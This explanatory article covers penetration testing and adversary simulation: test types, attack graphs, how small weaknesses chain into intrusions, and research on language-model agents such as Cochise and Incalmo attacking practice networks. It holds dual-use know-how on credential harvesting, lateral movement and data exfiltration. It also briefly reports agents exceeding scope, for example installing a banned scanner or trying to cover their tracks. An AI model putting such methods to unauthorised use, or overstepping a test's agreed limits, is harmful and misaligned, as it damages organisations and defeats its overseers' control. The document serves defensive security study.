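# AI-driven attack simulation: how models chain small weaknesses, and what this finds that code audits miss

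## Adversary simulation, penetration tests and code audits

In an adversary simulation, testers attack a computer system with its owner's prior agreement. They pursue a goal that a real attacker might have, such as copying the customer database or moving money out of an account, and they take steps that a real attacker could take. Human specialists have long done this work, but since about 2023 researchers have also given the attacker's role to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. This has made more pressing the old question of how much an organisation can learn about its safety by checking its software, and how much it can learn only by letting someone try to break in.

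An imaginary company sells theatre tickets online. An outside firm has read the shop's source code line by line and found nothing to correct. But the shop runs on rented cloud servers, and a woman in the marketing department uses the same password for her work account and a hobby forum, which has leaked it. Her work account needs to read only one folder of images, but whoever set it up let it read all of the company's storage because that was quicker. That storage includes a two-year-old backup file containing a database administrator's password in plain text, and the password still works. A stranger who finds the forum leak can therefore reach every customer's payment records without exploiting any flaw in the shop's code.

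This story illustrates most of the basic vocabulary. A *weakness* is any property of a system that helps an attacker, such as the reused password, the overly broad permission or the forgotten backup. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in software that lets someone break a security rule. If the shop's login page let in anyone who typed a specially crafted user name, that would be a vulnerability, and a working use of it would be an *exploit*. The company has no vulnerability of that sort, but its marketing account has a *misconfiguration*, which means that the cloud software works as designed and the settings are wrong. *Infrastructure* means everything around the code, including servers, cloud accounts, permissions, keys, build systems, suppliers and the people who run them. Logging in with the leaked password gives the stranger *initial access*, the first foothold inside, and moving from the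 marketing account to the administrator's is *lateral movement*.

The Bank of England and its fellow regulators run CBEST, a programme in which testers attack important British financial firms with the firms' consent. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, which draws on 13 such assessments, names weak identity controls and poor asset management among the gaps that keep producing new vulnerabilities. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* lists overly permissive access controls and plain-text passwords among the common findings. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* had already reported the permissive controls.

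### Five kinds of test

Whether a test would have caught the ticket company's problem depends on which test the company bought.

| Test | What it covers | Starting point | What counts as success | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Source code, compared with what it is meant to do | Full access to the code; the running system stays untouched | Finding places where the code departs from its purpose | A list of defects with suggested repairs |
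| Vulnerability scan | Machines and the services running on them | A range of network addresses, with or without a login | A match with a database of known flaws | A long list of possible vulnerabilities, some of them false alarms |
| Penetration test | An application, a system or a network | Outside or inside, by agreement | Getting past a security control | Confirmed vulnerabilities, a risk rating and advice |
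| Red-team exercise | The whole organisation, including staff and procedures | Usually outside, with the defenders unaware | Reaching an agreed goal | An account of the route and of how the defenders reacted |
| Breach-and-attack simulation | The defences: filters, alarms, monitoring | Wherever the owner places the tool, often inside | Learning whether the defences stop or report a known technique | A record of which techniques got through |

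In *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, still a standard text from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) distinguish examination from testing. Examiners read policies, diagrams, settings and logs, while testers interact with the running system. A code audit is a form of examination. The ticket company's auditors did their job properly. They compared the code with its purpose and found that the two agreed, but the marketing account's permissions were not in the code.

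Scarfone and colleagues write that testing is less likely than examination to turn up weaknesses of policy and configuration, because testers have little time and avoid techniques that could do damage. Somebody who read through the ticket company's cloud permissions would probably have noticed the marketing account. The auditors missed the problem because they were reading other documents. Any claim that simulated attacks find what audits miss therefore needs a second comparison, with a plain review of the settings.

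Someone reviewing settings can easily overlook their combined effect. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, point out that modern companies build their systems from services that trust one another across several providers, and that some routes to higher privileges exist only in the combined system. Vulnerability scanners are especially prone to missing such combinations. They are good at finding what Scarfone and colleagues call surface vulnerabilities, which exist independently of any others. But several low-risk vulnerabilities can combine into a serious one, and a scanner that rates each of them low gives its user false confidence. At the ticket company, a scanner might well report nothing, since a reused password matches no entry in a database of software flaws.

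Scarfone and colleagues propose penetration testing as the remedy. They write that most penetration testers look for combinations of vulnerabilities, on one machine or several, that give more access than any single vulnerability would. After planning, the testers gather information and then attack. After each successful attack, they gather information again, because they can now see parts of the system that they could not see before. Misconfigured settings come first in the guide's list of what testers typically exploit.

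The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a rulebook for simulated attacks on financial institutions, treats ordinary penetration tests as too narrow because they often cover one system in isolation and leave out the staff and procedures that a determined attacker would also target. A red-team exercise under the framework runs on live production systems for at least twelve weeks, follows at least three scenarios based on intelligence about likely attackers, and aims at agreed targets called flags. Only a small control group inside the institution knows about the exercise, and the institution does not pass or fail. Exercises are usually three years apart because they are so expensive.

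*Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes how the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) chained small weaknesses in a test attack on a critical infrastructure operator, which had requested the test. It lasted about three months. The team sent tailored emails to 13 employees, one of whom ran the attackers' programs, but a technical control stopped them. The team then got in through a web server that had an old, unpatched service facing the internet and a remote-control program probably left over from an earlier security exercise. The account they gained had more rights than it needed, which gave them full control of the server. From there they could read a shared file store because the organisation had loosened a setting to accommodate some older systems. In the home folders of hundreds of users, they found 61 private keys and a file containing a working password. About two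 weeks after first getting in, they controlled a server that governs logins across the organisation's Windows machines.

That story includes one software vulnerability, near the start. The organisation's own security staff had already reported it, but management had given the repair a low priority, which a code audit could not have shown. The exercise also had limits, as the team never found a way to the network where the operator's industrial equipment sits.

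Breach-and-attack simulation is related to these methods but cheaper. Software replays known attack techniques, on a schedule if the owner wants, and records whether the filters block them and the alarms go off. *Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025) surveys the tools that imitate attackers, which range from scripts that run one malicious command to platforms that work through whole sequences. The best known, MITRE's Caldera, has a library of more than 1,700 attack actions and can order them according to the rewards its user sets for particular results, but repeated runs generally produce the same sequence. That makes it useful for checking whether last month's repair to an alarm still works, but poorly suited to finding a route nobody has thought of.

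In practice these tests overlap, and vendors use the names loosely. He et al. count lateral movement as part of any complete penetration test, which makes a thorough one similar to a red-team exercise. A test's starting point and criterion for success are more informative than its label. The term "adversary simulation" is best reserved for tests that pursue an attacker's goal through a system, whatever the vendor calls them.

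### Assumed breach, and the word "simulation"

Many tests are *assumed breach* tests, which skip the break-in. The owner places the tester inside the network at the start, often with an ordinary employee's account, to see how far an intruder could get from there. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, put this kind of test midway between a scan and a red-team exercise. The tester usually tries to become the administrator of a network that runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and rights. Testers want to find as many weaknesses as they can, but they can reach most of them only by combining others, so they need depth as well as breadth.

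Testers may start inside the network because an attacker will eventually get in, and because breaching the perimeter takes weeks that could be spent testing the systems behind it. Real attackers may also have months to prepare and no legal or ethical limits, so the ECB's framework lets the control group give a stuck red team a "leg-up", typically access to a system or information about a target. The testers must record any leg-up, and the control group should not offer access to the flags themselves or switch off security controls. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* also argues for simulating attackers who already hold high privileges, because this tests the controls inside the network, where defences may be weaker than at the perimeter.

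However, a test that begins inside a network gives no evidence about how hard it is to get in. At the ticket company, an assumed-breach tester would start from the marketing account and reach the payment records, but never learn about the hobby forum. Similarly, an AI model that took over a network after its testers gave it the first foothold has shown what it can do from there, but not whether it could have got in on its own.

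"Simulation" is a misleading word for these tests. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks? — RCR Report*, explain that in an assumed breach simulation only the attacker is simulated. The testers carry out real hacking operations on the organisation's live network. The ECB lists service outages, system crashes, and the loss, alteration or disclosure of data among the risks.

Research on AI attackers tends to run real operations against an imitation network, called a cyber range, rather than imitate an attacker on a real network. Happe and Cito ran their prototype against five virtual Windows machines, and they advise rebuilding the practice network after every run because the prototype's actions are destructive. In research on attack planning, software computes a route through a model of a network and nobody attacks anything. A headline that an AI "simulated an attack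 on a company" could describe any of these three.

### MITRE ATT&CK

People who compare attacks need names for the steps, and they usually take them from ATT&CK, a free catalogue that MITRE, an American non-profit, has published since 2015. MITRE (2026) calls it a "common language" for defenders and bases it on observations of real attacks. The catalogue has three levels. A *tactic* is the purpose of a step, a *technique* is a way of achieving that purpose, and a *procedure* is a particular instance of the technique. The stranger in the ticket company's network uses the leaked password to get in (Initial Access), looks around the storage (Discovery), finds the administrator's password (Credential Access) and uses it to reach the database (Lateral Movement). CISA labelled its red team's steps in the same way so that defenders elsewhere could check their own systems against each one.

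The current version, dated 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It also adds techniques that involve AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Older texts list 14 tactics because the April release split the tactic of evading defences into two, one for staying hidden and one for disabling the defences (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

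Happe and Cito stress that ATT&CK is a classification, not a test environment or a method of attack. Knowing the names of its 227 techniques does not give anyone a route through a particular network. Because the catalogue is based on past attacks, it is weakest on methods that attackers have not yet tried. The ECB leaves room for such methods in its own tests by allowing one of the three scenarios to use methods not yet seen in real attacks.

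### From scripts to agents

Software automated attack steps long before language models existed, but it mostly ran each step separately. Happe and Cito give the example of a conventional scanner that can find a text file with account details in a shared folder but won't use those details in its other checks. The attack on the ticket company depends on that step. An *agent* here is a language model that acts through tools, sees the results and uses them to choose its next action. He and colleagues say that a model needs access to tools, feedback from the environment and a lasting memory to become an agent. Early systems such as PentestGPT had no access to tools, so a person had to type in the commands that the model suggested and report the results. An agent can read the text file, guess that a line in it is a password, try it somewhere else, and change its plan according to what it finds.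 However, Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues judged in late 2025 that language models planned poorly over many steps and sometimes invented facts, and in July 2026 He and colleagues still listed multi-stage attacks as an open problem. Both judgments rest largely on models that newer ones have since surpassed.

Three questions remain. The first is how several weaknesses, each too small to worry anyone, join into a route to the goal, and how a model finds that route. The second is what such a test reveals that a code audit does not. This has become a pressing commercial question in cryptocurrency because the usual assurance there is an audit of smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold and move funds by fixed rules), and a claim made in April 2026 is that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos moves security beyond such audits. The third is how good the evidence is, which depends on how much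 of it comes from practice networks, how often the testers supplied the first foothold, and whether anyone reviewed the code and settings of the same system for comparison.

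## How small weaknesses combine into one attack

An attack chain is a sequence of steps in which each step gives the attacker what the next one needs. A step's *preconditions* are what the attacker must hold before taking it, such as a password, an account or a connection to a particular machine. Its *effects* are what the attacker gains from it. If H is the set of everything the attacker holds, a step with preconditions P and effects E is possible when H contains everything in P. When the step succeeds, E is added to H. A chain is a list of steps, each possible when its turn comes, that ends with the goal in H.

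In *AEGIS* (2026), Tung, Shi and colleagues, who work for the Singapore Armed Forces, use almost this definition to plan attacks for a cyber-defence exercise. For each exploit, they record the footholds and network connections it requires, the footholds it adds, and how confident they are that it works. Some preconditions, such as these connections, are facts about the network, and defenders have the most control over those. When an administrator closes a connection or withdraws a permission, every step that relied on it becomes impossible.

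### Five weaknesses at a group of clinics

An imaginary group of clinics has asked a consultant to review its systems. She finds five weaknesses and rates each of them low. The attacker starts with a receptionist's account and wants the records of patients at every other clinic. (The service account in the table is an account that programs use instead of people.)

| Weakness | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Why the consultant rates it low |
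|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All staff can search old help-desk tickets, and one contains the password for a test machine | A staff account | The test machine's password | The test machine should hold no patient records |
| 2. The test machine accepts logins from the whole office network | A staff account and the password | An account on the test machine | Other staff don't know the password |
| 3. Anyone on the test machine can change a nightly job that runs under a service account | An account on the test machine | The service account | Only three developers have accounts there |
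| 4. The service account can read the backup system's settings, which include a key | The service account | The backup key | Nobody logs in as the service account |
| 5. The key opens every clinic's backups, though the job needs only one | The backup key | Everyone's records | Only the backup system should have the key |

Each rating is sensible on its own. But the consultant justifies each of the last four by saying that an attacker would lack something, and the weakness in the row above provides it.

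If she scores each weakness 3 out of 10 and the clinics repair only those that score 7 or more, they repair nothing. A cleverer formula for combining the scores wouldn't help either. Suppose a second group of clinics has the same list, except that its fourth weakness exposes a key to the office printers, which also scores 3. The receptionist's account there leads only to some printers, yet the sum, average and maximum of the scores are the same for both groups. The groups differ in whether one weakness's effect meets another's precondition, and the scores leave that out.

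There is only one route to the records, so repairing any of the five weaknesses breaks the chain, and the clinics can choose the quickest repair. Changing the test machine's password takes a few minutes.

Then a sixth weakness turns up in a spreadsheet that all staff can open, which contains the service account's password. With that password, an attacker can go straight from the receptionist's account to the service account and continue with weaknesses 4 and 5. The new password on the test machine does not block this route. The routes are now {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6, 4, 5}, and only repairing weakness 4 or weakness 5 would block both with a single repair.

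The seventh weakness is that a developer has copied real records onto the test machine. This creates a third route, {1, 2, 7}, and means the consultant's reason for rating weakness 1 low was wrong. No weakness lies on all three routes, so the clinics need at least two repairs. Of the 21 possible pairs, eight would close all three routes, for example 1 and 4. Repairing 4 and 5, which earlier looked like the thorough option, leaves the third route open.

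### Attack graphs

With seven weaknesses, a person can find the routes on paper. Twenty weaknesses allow 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 ordered chains of five, and in a typical network nearly all of them fail because the attacker cannot meet the preconditions of some step. A search guided by the preconditions is much quicker. It starts with what the attacker holds, goes through the unused weaknesses, adds the effects of each one the attacker can use, and repeats until a round adds nothing. Every round before the last uses up at least one weakness, so twenty weaknesses need at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 checks.

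That procedure finds what an attacker can reach, and an *attack graph* also records the routes to it. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) defines an attack graph as a compact representation of all paths through a system that end with the intruder succeeding. At the time, red teams drew these graphs by hand, which was slow and led to mistakes.

Sheyner and colleagues automated the drawing of attack graphs in another 2002 paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing (2004), *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. They used a model checker, a program that engineers use to look for errors in hardware designs. The researchers describe the network as a set of possible states, each specifying what runs where, which machines can reach or trust one another, and what rights the intruder has on each. Every attack step moves the network from one state to another.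 They then give the model checker a claim, such as that no intruder can take over the database machine without setting off an alarm. Their model checker returns every counter-example to the claim, where an ordinary one returns only the first it finds, and together these counter-examples form the attack graph.

The example network has two machines behind a firewall. A detector watches traffic from outside but not traffic between the two machines. On one undetected route, the intruder takes over the first machine through a flaw in its remote-login service and, from there, makes the second machine trust the first. The intruder can then log in to the second machine without a password and use a flaw in one of its programs to gain full control. Ordinary users log in every day, and this login is an attack step only because the previous step created the trust.

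This method tracks every state of the whole network, which takes a lot of computing time. The small example had 101 reachable states and took about five seconds. When the researchers added two machines, four kinds of attack step and several vulnerabilities, the number of reachable states rose to 6,190, and building the graph took two hours.

Choosing repairs is hard too. Longstaff and Wing's volume includes a proof that finding the smallest set of attack steps to block is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. Jha and his co-authors showed that this problem is equivalent to minimum hitting set, the task of finding the smallest set that includes at least one member of every group. At the clinics, each of the three routes is a group of attack steps.

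*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) could handle far larger networks by treating everything an attacker gains as permanent. Facts then only accumulate, so the order of the steps doesn't matter, as in the 210 checks above. Each rule has enabling conditions and a conclusion. Roughly, in one rule, if a program has a flaw that outsiders can exploit and the attacker can reach that program over the network, the attacker can run code with the program's rights. The tool analysed an artificial network of 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds.

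Ou and colleagues also ran it on part of a real network with seven hundred users. The workstations had four known vulnerabilities, but only one gave an attacker on the internet a route to users' files. Exploiting the other three required an account on the machine, which only trusted people had. The administrators repaired the one that mattered and didn't have to restart machines that had been running for months. So a graph can show which repairs are urgent and which can wait. This depends on where the attacker starts, though, because an assumed-breach tester begins with the kind of account that those three vulnerabilities required.

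Assuming that attackers keep what they gain also overstates what they can do. In trials by Tung and colleagues, an AI agent lost its connection to compromised machines eight times in three runs.

AI researchers had long studied this kind of problem, which they call *planning*. Boddy, Gohde and colleagues (2005), in *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning*, used an ordinary planner to generate sequences of exploits from an initial state to an attacker's goal. *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (2026) defines a planning problem in the standard way, as a set of states, a set of actions, a function from each state and action to the next state, an initial state, and a set of goal states. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal. Planners can find combinations that nobody had in mind when writing down the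 individual actions. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017) points out that attack trees, a related method, require less computation but cannot find attacks that arise from unforeseen combinations.

### Paths through people's accounts

After taking over one machine, an intruder may not need a software vulnerability to take over others. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, studied what they call identity snowball attacks. When an employee logs in to a computer, that computer can make requests on her behalf. An attacker who controls it can therefore take over any other machine that she administers, then repeat the process with the accounts of other people logged in there. The paper represents these attacks as a graph. Its points are machines, accounts and groups of accounts, and a link means that whoever controls one point can control the next.

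Dunagan and colleagues analysed 8.5 days of data from one organisation with almost 200,000 machines. From 981 of 1,000 randomly chosen machines, an attacker could compromise more than 1,000 others. The researchers blame an accumulation of decisions to grant privileges, each reasonable locally, which nobody had the tools to see as a whole. Their main calculation assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines. Even when they assumed that no login ever recurred and that the authority vanished immediately after use, the median attacker reached over 700 machines within a day.

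Their program proposed links to cut, and learned from which proposals an administrator would accept. Ten rounds, which took less than three hours' work in total, reduced the number of dangerous starting points from 981 to 41. The researchers also tried simpler rules that treat each group or account separately, much as the consultant judged the clinics' weaknesses. More than 503 dangerous starting points remained under a rule that withdrew administrator rights from the groups with the most members and machines. More than 776 remained under a rule that restricted each of the most powerful accounts to a single machine, and more than 240 remained under both rules together. This is strong evidence against judging weaknesses one at a time, but it comes from a single organisation, and from calculations on a graph rather than attacks.

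Companies now sell software for *attack-path management*, which means continually mapping such routes and removing the links that the most dangerous ones depend on. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) contrasts attack graphs with the access graphs that auditors use. An access graph records who may use what, while an attack graph also records which further accounts somebody could take over with that access. SpecterOps found that in some organisations every ordinary user was an administrator of every workstation, sometimes for years. Nobody noticed because the users never exercised the right.

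SpecterOps makes BloodHound, a well-known program for drawing these graphs, so it benefits if the problem seems large. But government agencies describe the problem in similar terms. *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, covers 17 common techniques for attacking Active Directory. It warns that relationships between users and systems are often hidden and overlooked, and that every user has enough permission to find and exploit weaknesses.

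### The odds of completing a long chain

Even when a route exists, the attacker has to carry out every step. If the steps succeed independently, the chance of completing the chain is the product of their separate chances. A chain of 32 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, has a 19% chance of being completed (0.95³²). At 99% per step, the chance is 72%. A modest improvement in a model's reliability at single steps can therefore let it complete much longer attacks.

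Retrying failed steps helps even more. With an 80% chance of success per step and one try at each, an attacker completes a 32-step chain less than once in a thousand runs. With three tries per step, the chance of passing each step rises to 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, and the chance of completing the chain rises to 77%.

Sheyner and colleagues multiplied probabilities in the same way to decide where a defender should put an extra sensor. In their two-machine network, every attack step works and the intruder's only risk is detection. They arbitrarily gave the detector an 80% chance of noticing the first break-in. The rest of the best route is unmonitored, so the intruder stays hidden with probability 0.2. In the results that Longstaff and Wing reprint, adding a sensor on the second machine lowers this to 0.16, while adding one on the connection between the machines lowers it to 0.025. The 0.025 matches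 the intruder's chance of slipping past the original detector twice and attacking the second machine directly (0.5 × 0.05). With a sensor on the connection, that direct route becomes the intruder's best option, so the value of a defence depends on the next-best route, as it did with the clinics' repairs.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the success rate of the whole chain only if each rate is measured on attackers who have already completed the earlier steps. Testers often measure steps separately, and the chain's success rate then depends heavily on whether the same runs fail at each step. Suppose each of 32 steps, tried alone, succeeds 95% of the time. The whole chain succeeds 95% of the time if the same runs fail at every step, but it may never succeed if different runs fail at different steps.

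Failures are correlated in practice. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, recorded a two-day exercise in which Swedish specialists took over more than 40 machines, using the same Windows vulnerability in 24 cases. An attacker without a working exploit for that vulnerability might have failed in all 24.

Retries can repeat the same mistakes. Tung and colleagues gave two AI tools three runs each on a practice network, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a September 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken. One tool never got in, and the other got in every time but never reached a second machine. The first tool rejected an exploit that a skilled tester would have tried, because the version number looked wrong, and in all three runs it kept studying unpromising flaws on one web server. A fourth run would probably have gone the same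 way. An 80% chance of success per try gives a 99.2% chance of at least one success in three tries only if the tries are independent. Failed attempts can also lock an account or alert the defenders, which makes later tries harder.

### Two meanings of "chaining"

"Chaining" can mean two things. The first is joining several bugs in a single program into one exploit. For example, one bug might disclose where the program keeps something in memory and another might let the attacker overwrite it, though neither would be much use alone. The browser and operating-system exploits discussed later in connection with Claude Mythos are of this kind. The second is joining weaknesses across machines, accounts and organisations into one intrusion, as at the clinics or in the real five-step chain in the UK AI Security Institute's cloud, described later.

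Single-program exploits and intrusions into an organisation are easy to confuse because both can be described as chains of preconditions and effects. In a single-program exploit, every link is in that program's code, so a sufficiently good reader of the code could find them all, and the vendor can repair them for every customer at once. An intrusion usually also depends on settings, permissions and habits that exist only in one organisation. For example, nobody could find the password in the clinics' help-desk ticket by reading the help-desk software's code. A model's success at one kind of chaining is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do at the other.

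Some cases fall between the two. *Hybrid Privilege Escalation and Remote Code Execution Exploit Chains* (2025) models short intrusions that combine exploits for getting into a machine with exploits for gaining more rights once inside. The flaws may both be in code, but they can be in different programs, and whether those programs run on the same machine depends on how someone set it up.

A vulnerability that Microsoft disclosed in July 2024 is a harder test. It affected VMware's ESXi, software that runs many virtual machines on one physical computer. If an organisation connected ESXi to Active Directory, ESXi gave full control to members of any group with a particular name, whether or not anyone had created the group on purpose. The flaw looks like a bug in one program, and VMware fixed it in a new version, but an attacker also needed a way to create or join the group. SpecterOps found that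 misconfigured permissions and inherited rights provided one in several real organisations, sometimes to all authenticated users. Someone reading ESXi's code could have found the rule about the group's name, but would have had to examine the organisation's directory to learn whether three administrators or thousands of employees could exploit it. The attack is an intrusion in which one step exploits a vulnerability, and it would still be an intrusion if that step used an exploit made of several bugs.

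### Why defenders can't simply compute the graph

None of the methods for searching a graph needs a language model. MulVAL was fast enough in 2005, and Hoffmann writes in *Simulated Penetration Testing* that penetration-testing firms have used classical planning commercially since 2010. This suggests that defenders could compute their own attack graphs without a language model. A systematic search also has an advantage over an AI attacker because it can list every route in the model of the network, while an agent that reaches its goal has found only one.

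This is a good objection about the search, but somebody has to build the graph first and keep it current. MulVAL needs the vulnerabilities on each machine, the machines' settings, the firewall rules, the users and their accounts, and rules for how these interact. The organisation that Dunagan and colleagues studied had spent several person-years building the systems that supplied their data, and its records of administrator rights could still lag behind recent changes. BloodHound covered only Active Directory when SpecterOps released it in 2016. Its developers have since added other products, but the graph still lacks routes through any product they haven't added.

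Sommestad and Sandström measured how much an incomplete graph matters. Before the attackers started, MulVAL used results from a commercial vulnerability scanner to predict which of 199 machines an attacker could fully control. The attackers took over a larger share of the machines it classed as impossible (34 of 119, or 29%) than of those it classed as possible (6 of 80, or 8%).

The 8% is weak evidence against MulVAL, because a machine that survives two days of attack isn't necessarily safe. The 29% is stronger evidence. In all 34 cases, the attackers used a vulnerability that the scanner had missed. Adding the missing vulnerabilities corrected only 7 of the 34 predictions, because MulVAL also treated exploits from outside as giving limited rights, when these gave full control. With both errors corrected by hand, it predicted all 40 successful attacks. The search had therefore worked properly,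 but on wrong information. It had also produced almost half a million routes, far too many for anyone to read.

Hoffmann notes a related limitation of classical planners, which is that they ignore the attacker's incomplete knowledge. *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, by Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, proposes planning under uncertainty instead. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) combines a planner with a language model that works out what each action has achieved during the attack, so the planner no longer needs a complete description at the start. *CVE2AP* (2026) uses language models to write attack paths, with their preconditions and effects, in a standard planning language.

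Tung and colleagues go furthest in building the graph from the real network. They give their system full access to the exercise network. A language model looks up known vulnerabilities for the software on each machine and suggests misconfigurations, and an agent then tries each exploit separately. The agent must leave a file in an agreed place to show that an exploit worked, and the system checks for that file instead of relying on the agent's report. Only exploits that pass this check go into the graph. The system then searches for a route by carrying out the exploits. For a 46-machine exercise, it cut preparation from months to days. Full access gives the system a considerable advantage over a real attacker, but the network's owner has the same access.

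At the clinics, a conventional tool with up-to-date permission data could probably find weaknesses 4 and 5 and the link between them. It would probably miss weakness 1, just as a scanner would miss the ticket company's reused password. But a language model could search thousands of help-desk tickets for a password.

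## How an AI agent carries out a simulated attack

Suppose the clinics build a practice copy of their network and let an AI agent attack it. They give the agent a receptionist's account and ask it to reach patient records at all the other clinics. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers on such agents, describes a loop in which the agent observes, acts and reasons about the result.

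The clinics first set the goal and the scope, meaning which machines the agent may touch, which techniques are off limits and when it has to stop. The agent then lists the machines it can reach and the programs a receptionist can open, including the help-desk search. From this it forms the hypothesis that somebody has probably pasted a password into a ticket. It searches the tickets and finds one that mentions a test machine and contains something that looks like a password.

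Now the agent has to update what it knows. It can easily go wrong here by assuming that the password gives it an account on the test machine before it has tried to log in. If the login works, the agent repeats the loop from that machine, where it can see more. If the login fails, the agent should record the failure and return to the last point where it had untried options, where it might open the shared spreadsheet instead.

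Early agents rarely went back to try another approach. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) compares an old and a new version of PentestGPT on 13 practice machines. On average, the old version went 12.4 steps into one approach before switching to another, compared with 5.1 for the new version. The number of successful switches per machine rose from 0.4 to 2.6.

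Testers usually state the scope of the attack in the agent's instructions. Happe and Cito gave their agent a range of addresses to attack and a list of addresses to leave alone, and told it not to guess passwords by repeatedly trying to log in, which can lock people out. They also banned one large vulnerability scanner because, in early trials, the agent had installed it and started a database update that can take six hours. Instructions are a weak boundary because nothing forces a model to follow them. In their replication report, Happe and Cito note that testers can also switch off the attacking machine's internet connection, a restriction that works whatever the model does. Nie and colleagues conclude from their review that researchers have built agents that can act but have not yet built ones with bounded authority.

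### What the scaffold supplies

The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold must send it the relevant details of the attack so far with each call. Those details must fit in the model's *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

The simplest scaffold appends every result to one growing transcript. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, found that this transcript fills up quickly. After 108 commands, one agent's transcript had reached 54,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a single command had added more than 30,000 characters of file paths. A password found on one machine may become useful only much later, on another, by which time it is hard to find among output like this. Long output can also be expensive. In an early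 trial of Happe and Cito's prototype, the agent printed an entire list of common passwords, which cost them $10.

One remedy is to summarise. An agent described in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) keeps its latest messages word for word and replaces older ones with a single summary. It stores key facts and evidence separately, in a graph. This matters because a summary can lose details, and a password with one wrong character won't work. Another remedy is a task list. PentestGPT introduced a tree of tasks and subtasks, with findings noted beside the tasks that produced them.

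Scaffolds can also divide the work among several models. One might plan, another might carry out the plan, and a third might check the results. The planner can then work from short reports, and the testers can pay for a strong model only where they need one.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* measures what some of these parts contribute, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Better tools raised the score on a set of self-contained hacking challenges from 54 to 68. On a practice company network, better tools alone made no difference, and the agent took over two machines either way. A fuller version of the system took over three, and adding memory raised that to four because the agent kept the login details it needed for the fourth. One machine is a small difference, but it fits the idea that keeping track of earlier findings matters more in a network attack than in a self-contained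 challenge.

### Cochise: general tools and a task list

Happe and Cito's prototype, Cochise, leaves nearly every decision to language models. In the trial of early 2025 it combined two OpenAI models, though it is often described as a single agent. The planner, o1, kept the task tree and chose the next task. The executor, GPT-4o, received that task and could run any program on a Linux machine inside the practice network. After at most ten rounds it reported back, and the scaffold erased the executor's history. Anything the planner did not write into the tree was then lost, but testers could resume an old attack from a saved tree.

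The practice network was Game of Active Directory, or GOAD, a free training environment with five Windows servers, simulated users and many deliberate weaknesses. The agent began inside the network with a list of possible user names, such as a tester might gather from public sources. It took over at least one account in each of six two-hour runs. It averaged 1.8 accounts per run and took over five different accounts overall. Happe and Cito counted an account only if the agent obtained its password in plain text or successfully used stolen login data. The agent also left an average of 6.5 promising leads unexplored per run.

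Each account the agent took over cost $17.47 on average. Happe and Cito compare this with the $100 to $300 an hour that testing firms charge. The comparison slightly favors the agent, because customers pay a firm for a whole assessment, not single accounts. Taking over an account is also easier than gaining control of the whole network, which is the human tester's usual goal.

More than a third of the executor's commands (35.9%) were invalid. One password-cracking program failed 94% of the time because the executor gave it malformed data. Most such errors did little harm, since the program immediately returned an error message and the executor could try again. The dangerous errors were commands that looked correct but referred to something that didn't exist. The tools reported these as network failures, which could mislead the executor about the state of the network.

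Three files in shared folders show what the models added to conventional scanning. The first was a script containing a password, which the agent recognised whenever it analysed the file. The second was a message between two employees that hinted at a password. The agent noticed the employees' names but did not match them to their accounts or try the hint. The third contained an encrypted password, which the agent failed to decrypt. The agent could therefore already carry out the first step of the attack on the clinics, as long as the password was stored in plain text.

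Because GOAD is public, the models might have seen its solutions in training. Happe and Cito searched the logs for shortcuts, such as the agent using a password before finding it, and found none. This rules out crude copying, though the models could still have benefited from reading about similar networks.

### Incalmo: choosing actions that other software carries out

Singer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, didn't want the model to type the commands itself. They had studied how existing tools failed on networks of many machines. The best tool, a simple scaffold with instructions co-written with an expert, spent between 47% and 90% of its effort on tasks unrelated to the goal. When it chose a relevant task, it often got the commands wrong. PentestGPT repeatedly tried to cover its tracks on the attacker's own machine.

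In the Incalmo scaffold, the model chooses among five kinds of action: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining more privileges, searching for information and copying data out. Ordinary programs then carry out the chosen action. If the model chooses to move to a certain machine, for example, a program looks up known exploits for that machine's vulnerabilities and runs them. The scaffold also keeps a database of everything discovered, uses it to compute possible attack routes, and manages the connections to captured machines.

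One practice network imitates that of the credit agency Equifax, from which attackers stole data in 2017. Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 scanned the network from outside, found vulnerable web servers and took over one of them, which gave it no further access. It then took over another and found login details stored there in plain text. The model used these to open the databases and had the data copied out through a web server. Incalmo extracted the data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes.

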